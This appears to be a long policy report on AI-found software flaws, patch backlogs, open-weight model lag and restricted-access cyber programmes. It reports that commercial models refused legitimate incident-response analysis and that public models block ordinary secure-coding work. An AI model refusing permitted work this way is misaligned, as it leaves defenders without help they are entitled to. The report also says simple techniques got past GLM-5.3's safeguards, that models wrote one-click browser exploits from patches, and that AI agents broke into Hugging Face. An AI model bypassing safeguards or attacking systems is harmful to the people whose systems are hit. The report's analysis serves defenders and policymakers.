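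There are far fewer attacks than one might expect if attackers usually have an exploit within days and companies take six weeks or more to install fixes. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, but the number exploited rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have used 14, or 1.3%, about the rate for all flaws. Rapid7 similarly found that disclosures of serious flaws doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number confirmed as exploited fell from 45 to 40.

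Slow patching had not yet led to a wave of attacks by mid-2026. It might be too early to tell, because evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published. Access to the strongest exploit-writing model was also restricted for most of that period.

### The repair queue

Defenders can't install a fix until someone writes it. Anthropic's models have been searching open-source projects for flaws since late 2025, and the company publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws they find. One of six outside security firms checks each suspected flaw, called a candidate, before a report goes to the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends reports directly to maintainers who prefer to get everything unchecked.

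In April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the candidates. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the figures for 22 May to a mailing list for open-source security, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
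| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both shares have risen, but the number of reported flaws without a fix has grown much more. In those 164 days, the models produced about 91 candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers fixed about three. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no fix, three times as many as in May. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported no more.

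Like the maintainers, the people who check and report flaws can't keep up. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed, but only 1,862 reports to maintainers had come from these reviews. That left about 4,100 confirmed flaws unreported, though some will be duplicates or bugs that were already known.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before publication, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason can now be checked, because the 90 days have run out for all 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no fix in November.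 Duplicates that Anthropic later removed might account for some of these unfixed reports, but surely not most of them.

Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and in May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported had been patched.

The long queue creates a difficult choice about deadlines. Publishing a flaw that is still unfixed after 90 days would reveal it to attackers, but waiting takes away the pressure on maintainers to fix it. Garrity noted in July that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadline without being published.

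*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside check of the figures, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Eighteen flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, which will happen more often the longer reports wait. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The security firms had agreed with Claude much more often, but maintainers know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. If the maintainers are right, the queue is less dangerous than its length suggests, although they still have to read the less serious half of the reports before setting them aside.

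Anthropic's own checks have also shortened the list. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals were lower than October's because many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates. It defines "patched" as a fix that landed after the report and does not count how many people have installed the fix, so the totals don't show whether the clinic or the council has done so.

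### Help for the maintainers

OpenAI's response to the queue is Patch the Planet, which it launched in June with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI pays expert researchers and gives them its models, and the researchers work directly with open-source maintainers. After agreeing with each project on what it wants, they check the findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before sending anything to the maintainers. These steps are most of the work needed to clear Anthropic's queue. More than 30 projects signed up initially, including curl and the programming languages Python and Go. OpenAI reported that a first five-day sprint across several projects produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches, with more on the way.

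Dozens of patches in five days is faster than the three a day across Anthropic's 680 projects. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI didn't say how many of its patches fixed vulnerabilities, and a sprint with paid experts is hard to keep up for a year. But it suggests that money and skilled people can speed up repairs even where the maintainers are volunteers.

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July to coordinate the repair of security flaws. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry and decides which are most urgent. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments as members, along with open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the government did not name. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the government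 had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect the data. Protection matters because a central list of serious unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies.

In August, CISA and the Treasury presented a tool for Gold Eagle that spots duplicate reports and helps validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). This would help Postbox's volunteers if ten strangers had run the same scanner on their code, but it would not write the fix. On the day Gold Eagle launched, analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more (Hsiao, 2026, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*). The experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme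 could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Meanwhile another government programme, the National Vulnerability Database, was cutting back. It adds details such as severity ratings to the public catalogue of flaws, and many companies rely on it. On 15 April it began to prioritise flaws that attackers are known to use and software that the federal government runs. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites this as evidence that flaws are being reported faster than anyone can check, rank and fix them.

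### Does a second discovery model add anything?

Suppose Postbox's volunteers can fix four flaws a month and used to hear about one. A first company's model finds ten a month, so they now fix four instead of one. When a rival releases a comparable model that also finds ten a month, the volunteers still fix four, so the second model lengthens their queue without making Postbox safer. If it mostly finds the same flaws, it makes things slightly worse, because the volunteers have to work out which reports are duplicates.

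Attackers are not limited by how quickly volunteers can repair software. They need only one flaw that the volunteers have not fixed, and the second model gives them another chance to find it, if they can get access. So when repair is the bottleneck, a competitor's later release of a model that finds flaws helps defenders less than the first release did, and may help attackers more.

The open-source figures mostly fit this argument. Between May and late August, maintainers fixed about three a day of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The rate stayed about the same until November while reports kept coming, so finding more flaws did not lead to more fixes, at least not within a few months.

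The argument assumes that the volunteers pick their four fixes at random, but they would presumably start with the worst flaws. Fixing the worst four of twenty flaws is better than fixing the worst four of ten, so a second model helps even an already overloaded project, provided that somebody can tell which flaws are worst. Claude and the maintainers disagreed about which ones were. Flaws that both models find are probably good candidates to fix first, since an attacker with either model could find them.

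It also matters who does the repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about a hundred a day. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, without depending on volunteers or a disclosure process. OpenAI reports that reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed since March, and that software has judged another 500,000 to be fixed. These totals are hard to interpret because a "finding" may be trivial. Still, a company that can fix a hundred flaws a day has much more use for a second model than Postbox does, and Mozilla probably would have had a use for one too.

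According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it. A flaw caught before release needs no disclosure or update, and it never becomes an N-day for attackers to study. A second model helps secure new code to the extent that it finds flaws the first one misses.

The bottleneck argument is strongest for old open-source code with few maintainers, including a lot of the software everyone else depends on. It is weak for companies with their own engineers, and weaker still for unreleased code. A follower release helps defenders most if it comes with people to do the repairs, as Patch the Planet does, or reaches defenders who had no such model before. By Commey's test, a second model that only lengthens the queue of repairs gives defenders no head start, because they have not deployed any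 fixes.

### Shortening the gap

Software makers can shorten the patch gap themselves. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, so users should be able to get a fix within days rather than weeks. A project could also keep a security fix out of its public code until the day of release, although fewer people would then test it. Testing is the main reason not to hurry, since a faulty patch can also do harm, for example by breaking a hospital's booking system. As Landolt's game suggested, a model that tests patches well might do more for defenders than one that finds more flaws.

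The rest of the gap depends on users, and automatic installation removes most of them from the process. Microsoft already issues some urgent Windows patches that need no restart. A recent CISA directive calls for US government agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, compared with Verizon's median of 43. In Landolt's game, 16 days was fast enough to defeat patch diffing, but attackers got only one attempt a week. Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits in half a day, so 16 days is almost certainly too slow now. Three days would still leave attackers some time, but much less, and most of them still have to find their targets after they have the exploit.

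Defenders can't reliably install fixes in time when an exploit takes an hour to write. Xiao and colleagues therefore think the more lasting remedy is to have fewer flaws to patch. One way is to rewrite important parts of a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. In such a language, Postbox's old routine would have stopped with an error when a file overstated its size, instead of sending back the passwords. Protections built into processors and operating systems can also block whole families of exploits, including ones for flaws nobody has found yet.

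Roughly 70% of the catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of this kind. Anthropic was looking for memory errors, so they probably make up a smaller share of all flaws. The rest include flaws that let attackers forge certificates, skip login checks or hide database commands in a web form, and Rust prevents none of those. Rewriting old code is also slow and can introduce new mistakes. Postbox's volunteers, who manage four fixes a month, won't have time to do it themselves, though a model might do much of it for them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can help rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages.

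Some machines will not benefit from any of this. Factory controllers, medical scanners and cheap connected devices often run software that only the manufacturer can change, or can stop for maintenance only a few times a year. Their owners have to assume that attackers will have an exploit before the machines are patched. Anthropic's advice to them is mostly old: set up networks securely by default, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep thorough logs to detect break-ins. These measures work whether or not a patch arrives in time, but most British businesses did not require a second proof of identity.

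## How long does a first mover's head start last?

Most organisations take weeks or months to install a fix, so a head start of a few days helps them very little, while a year could help a great deal. A head start ends most decisively when an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can recall the model once it is released. The main evidence on how long a head start lasts is therefore how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

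### The lag in months

The most detailed estimate is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tasks, matched each open-weight model with a closed one that did about as well, and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

Seventy of the tasks were short ones, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest required more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

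AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight models did worse here. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going.

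Based on both tests, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. But Commey notes that AISI has not published the 2025 results for each model, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing depends on which models it chose.

Other estimates are similar. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on security (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking jobs that models can finish, put the lag at about 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days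 behind and Amazon Ergo 177.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At list prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

The $1.19 is the price of one attempt, successful or not, and DeepSeek V4-Pro usually stopped early. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one Opus run, but that helps only if some attempts get further than others. AISI did not buy access to the open-weight models from the companies whose prices it used, so the real costs may differ. The figures also leave out the attacker's time and, because the simulation starts inside the network, the work of getting in. The simulated network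 has no defenders. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

AISI warned that these lags are a poor guide to how fast open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If the best open-weight models had kept trailing the trend by four months, none would have matched Mythos Preview until about March 2027.

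Governments expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks sooner. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that they were only months away.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights, the model's parameters, eleven days later. In joint testing by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, so an open-weight model that could sometimes do the same was available 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

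Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leading models, though. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench it never took full control of the V8 engine in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. These were preliminary tests on a small set of tasks, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

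GLM-5.3 came much closer. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, about a point below what OpenAI had reported for the full GPT-5.5-Cyber 53 days before GLM-5.3 was announced. On ExploitBench, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better among the models that Z.ai compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a very short head start.

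Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the joint test of Kimi K3 also found weak safeguards in an open-weight model.

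Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly lower. It scores 160, above GPT-5.4 (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leaders.

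Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This is longer than AISI's estimate, but the lag had probably not changed much, because the two organisations seem to count differently. Epoch AI appears to count back from October, when it published the figure, while AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. Counted AISI's way, GLM-5.3 was roughly five months behind GPT-5.4, which came out in March.

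A more direct test came in November. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had added to Firefox's public code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", meaning that the victim only has to open a link. Anthropic had reported a similar result with Mythos Preview in June. Lee's test wasn't a repeat of Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally good, but it does show that one of Mythos Preview's most worrying abilities is now available without Anthropic's permission.

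If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That would give Glasswing's members a head start of just under five months over people using open-weight models to write exploits, plus any early access before April. On Epoch AI's broader index, Mythos Preview was still ahead in October.

The companies with the best closed models have since released stronger ones. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on the index. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Only defenders who have these models are ahead again.

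### Two ways to catch up

A follower can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. The likely reasoning is that Claude declines most requests for exploits, so a company copying its answers would collect few examples to learn from. In that case, refusals would slow down rival companies as well as individual criminals. But a model with little security training would do just as badly, so Kimi K3's results are weak evidence for the accusation.

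Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it took a different route, keeping GLM-5.2's base model and making every improvement in post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the two models 59 days apart, and by its figures GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit-writing tests.

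If that account is complete, Anthropic could not have prevented GLM-5.3 by guarding Mythos Preview more carefully, because Z.ai did not need Mythos Preview's answers. Z.ai also writes that GLM-5.3's security skills developed faster than it expected as it scaled up training. Other companies with a good base model could presumably produce a similar model within months, perhaps unintentionally.

A published model can still be too large for many people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Neither a small criminal gang nor the clinic that runs Postbox is likely to own that many. By contrast, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs on a single processor.

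Criminals may be able to use large open-weight models without owning the hardware to run them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects an underground market in which some people run these models and sell access to others, much as criminals already sell stolen passwords and exploits.

### Will defenders finish in time?

A head start helps only if defenders use it before it ends. Commey gives a formula for the chance that the selected defenders deploy protection before attackers get an adequate substitute and before τ, the date when the company releases the model to everyone.

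Commey assumes that each clock can stop at any moment with a constant probability. If defenders take a quarter of a year on average, their rate, written μ, is 4 a year. Attackers have a rate too, written λ. The chance that defenders finish in time is then

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if the company never releases the model, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date. When the window is short, the second part is small, because probably neither side will have finished by then.

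These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Commey. Suppose the window is six months, so τ is 0.5. AISI's lag of four to seven months has a midpoint of 5.5 months, which gives λ = 2.18 a year. Deploying a fix in 63 days, the industry average that Landolt and colleagues used, gives μ = 5.79. The first part of the formula is 5.79/7.97, or 0.73, and the second is 0.98. Their product is 0.71, the defenders' chance of finishing in time.

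If a rival's release gives attackers a second way to get a substitute, one that takes three months on average, λ rises by 4 to 6.18. The release might be a closed model with weak safeguards, or an open-weight model that follows faster than usual. Attackers then get a substitute after 59 days on average, about as long as the defenders need, and the defenders' chance falls to 0.48. The table gives the same calculation for slower and faster defenders.

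| Defenders' average time to deploy | Chance without the rival | Chance with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 63 days | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 123 days (construction companies, in Edgescan's data) | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Two years | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The rival reduces fast defenders' chances more in absolute terms, but defenders who need two years had almost no head start to lose. A longer window wouldn't help them much either, since even if the company never released the model, their chance without a rival would rise only from 0.14 to 0.19. For the ordinary defender, halving the time to deploy would reverse about three-quarters of the reduction caused by the rival.

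If a follower's public release closes the window, τ is the day of that release. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so a defender who needs 63 days would have had a 0.21 chance of finishing in time, assuming GPT-5.5 was a full substitute. With Z.ai's two-week window for GLM-5.3, the chance is 0.19.

These chances depend heavily on the assumption of constant probability, which gives attackers a 17% chance of getting a substitute within the first month. Open-weight models have arrived more predictably than that. If attackers always had to wait exactly 5.5 months, the defender who needs 63 days would finish first 93% of the time. But attackers can also get a substitute in less predictable ways, such as theft, so the real chances are probably somewhere in between.

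The illustration is also too favorable to defenders because its 63 days leave out the time they need to find the flaws with a new model. Commey's formula treats all the selected defenders as a single defender, and it leaves out failed fixes and leaks from people with early access.

λ is the weakest number, because the lag between release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker takes to get a usable substitute. An attacker may need longer, since after the weights come out someone has to find hardware, build tools around the model and learn to use them. An attacker who can get past the safeguards of a closed model already on sale may need less time. A substitute for one job may also be useless for another. Commey points out that a model may be good enough to find flaws but unable to carry out a break-in.

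### Delaying the wrong side

Restricting access is meant to delay attackers, but it also delays every defender not on the list. Commey's main argument is that a capable attacker may get around the restriction sooner than a small defender. A spy agency or organised gang can steal a model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one. Postbox's two volunteers are unlikely to do any of this.

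In Commey's example, capable attackers get a substitute for a restricted model after 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If attackers took only 5.5 months on average, as in the illustration above, only 11% of them would still have lacked a substitute after a year. Commey concludes that the faster attackers can find substitutes, the less a company achieves by withholding the model from them, and the more of the burden falls on defenders.

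Saxe made this case more bluntly in June, arguing that attackers had just gained access to near-frontier open-weight models while defenders could not use Mythos. But at the time, attackers still lacked the skill that had made Anthropic hold Mythos Preview back, because GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which rarely managed a working exploit. Saxe's argument is much stronger since the release of GLM-5.3.

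Z.ai made a similar argument for its model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving them to a few closed-model companies. Z.ai has a product to promote, but the point about small teams is fair. Fasano and colleagues criticize the release of GLM-5.3 but also accept that it can help defenders.

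A real case occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's security staff tried to use AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Commey warns against reading too much into this. Nobody ran the same records through both kinds of model under controlled conditions, and Hugging Face didn't say which companies' models had refused or how long it would have taken to get an exception. A vetted account with fewer refusals might also have solved the problem without an open-weight model.

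The strongest argument against release concerns attackers with little skill or money. They would never steal or distil a model, so without a public release they would get almost none of its benefit. Commey calls them opportunistic attackers, and there may be a great many of them. Safeguards on an open-weight model could still deter some of them, even though an expert can remove the safeguards. The argument for release also fails if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

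To see how these effects balance, Commey compared four policies:

- keeping the model behind the company's own service
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards
- publishing the weights with almost no safeguards

Commey scored the policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, covering things like the amount of casual misuse and how fast defenders deploy. Each of the four came out best somewhere:

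| Policy | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then public | 31.3% |
| Company-controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Open weights with safeguards did best when many independent defenders each added something, for example by checking software that nobody else looks at. The wider benefits of access and the damage from a disaster at the company controlling the model mattered at least as much as how fast attackers found substitutes.

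The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7%. Under Commey's starting assumptions, the best defender-first window is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed, so Commey advises against treating it as a recommendation.

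Commey also tried delaying when each side could use a published model. Starting from the baseline assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders got the model working sooner than capable attackers did. Commey suggests that companies and researchers record four dates for every model: when its maker announces it, when people can use it online, when the weights come out, and when particular groups of attackers and defenders have it working. Only the first three are public for Kimi K3.

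## Do restricted-access programmes reach defenders and keep attackers out?

A company that restricts a model has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic at first picked the defenders itself, while OpenAI let people apply and checked who they were.

### How Anthropic picked its partners

Project Glasswing started in April with eleven launch partners (twelve counting Anthropic) and more than 40 other organisations, all of them invited. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use Mythos Preview. Postbox, which about three thousand organisations run, would not have qualified.

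Other security professionals could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Every tier includes the company's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1, so the tiers seem to differ in which requests the safeguards allow rather than in how capable the models are.

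Glasswing's members moved straight into the top tier. The US government takes part in vetting new applicants, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*.

### How OpenAI checks applicants

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. If the researcher who found the Postbox flaw applied on her own, she would have to be at least 18 and have a paid plan, according to OpenAI's help page. She would also have to turn on a security setting that disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text, and register a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in. After she proved her identity, OpenAI would decide whether to give her access.

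Finishing these steps doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the risk, her intended use and her ability to strengthen security more widely. In April it promised "clear, objective criteria", but assessing her ability to strengthen security more widely is a judgement about who matters, much like Anthropic's.

If OpenAI approves her, she gets Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which includes the security-specialised models.

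OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. The applicant fills in a form, and an outside firm, Persona, checks that it is the business it claims to be. OpenAI then does its own checks and approves the organisation for Blue, Red or both. An administrator must then switch Daybreak on for particular staff, because it is off by default.

Red customers must also use a single company-wide login system. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and, by default, accepts automated requests only from networks the customer has registered.

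Monitoring is harder when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not store its data. OpenAI warned in April that such customers might face limits on its more permissive models, because it cannot see what they do. It now generally requires them to set up extra safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber without data storage.

Finally, users legally commit to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and not to resell their access or build it into services for customers.

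The table compares the tiers with what each company offers everyone else.

| Access | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public models | Anyone | Reviewing code, writing patches and general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Ranking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Simulated break-ins and writing exploits, with GPT-5.6-Cyber |
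| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | The same work with a newer model |
| Anthropic's public models | Anyone | General use, with most security work blocked |
| Anthropic's defensive tier | Public bodies, companies and universities | Running security centres and analysing flaws |
| Anthropic's red-team tier | Approved security teams | Simulated attacks, except work that could cause damage on a large scale |
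| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Glasswing members and a few others | Testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, telephone networks, bank transfers and government systems |

OpenAI's public models also refuse less cyber work than Anthropic's. Anthropic writes that its public models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce wrongful blocks on ordinary secure coding. When ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw, it offered alternatives, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the vulnerable version and rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs. Postbox's volunteers mainly need to find flaws and write fixes, so they could probably do much of their work with an ordinary OpenAI account. That account would not be enough for the researcher, who sometimes needs a working exploit to prove her point.

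On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level skill to the public. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. That release is consistent with the statement only because Fable 5 passes security requests to a weaker model, a blunt restriction that keeps out defenders as well as attackers.

### Who got in

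According to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, every organisation in the first Glasswing group had its headquarters in the United States. The June group covered more than 15 countries and brought in power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

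Ten days after that expansion, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, and only a set of US organisations later regained access. A European hospital group's access therefore depends on decisions in Washington as well as on Anthropic's opinion of the group.

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Its Glasswing programme then had about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those.

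OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams would have reached perhaps a few per cent of defenders, and far fewer could use its strongest security model. When OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, only about 30 partners had access, according to the security news site CyberMaterial. That was a much shorter list than Glasswing's, although OpenAI had argued for broad access. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers only in November, three months after its release, as it began the same process with GPT-6 Cyber.

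Independent researchers who pass every check also face the same refusals as everybody else on the newest models. As of late 2026, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra or any of the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models that the help page lists. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduction to Astra.

The clinic that runs Postbox has no security staff who could apply for access. Its contractor could apply, but OpenAI's rules limit Daybreak to a customer's internal work and exclude security services the customer sells to others. OpenAI sends firms that sell these services to a separate partner programme, so the clinic benefits only if its contractor joins that programme.

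Critics worry most about open-source maintainers. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the contracts, while the projects their software depends on have no such budgets, leaving maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools".

Both companies have tried to address this with money and free services. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when Glasswing began. By April, OpenAI had provided free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it now advertises $1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders. Critical infrastructure companies, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidised access, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

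Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, may suit Postbox better. Projects that sign up get regular free scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic runs the model, so the volunteers get the findings without needing access to a tool that also writes exploits. They would not need hardware keys or a company login system, and an attacker who broke into their accounts would get reports about Postbox but not a tool for attacking other software.

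This approach avoids most of the conflict between wide access and safety when the goal is to find flaws in public code. It doesn't cover the clinic's network, and the volunteers still have to fix what the scans find.

### Can the programmes keep attackers out?

The checks target different kinds of attacker. An impostor has to get through the identity check, and someone who steals a password still needs the hardware key. If an approved user turns to crime, OpenAI knows their real name and monitors their use.

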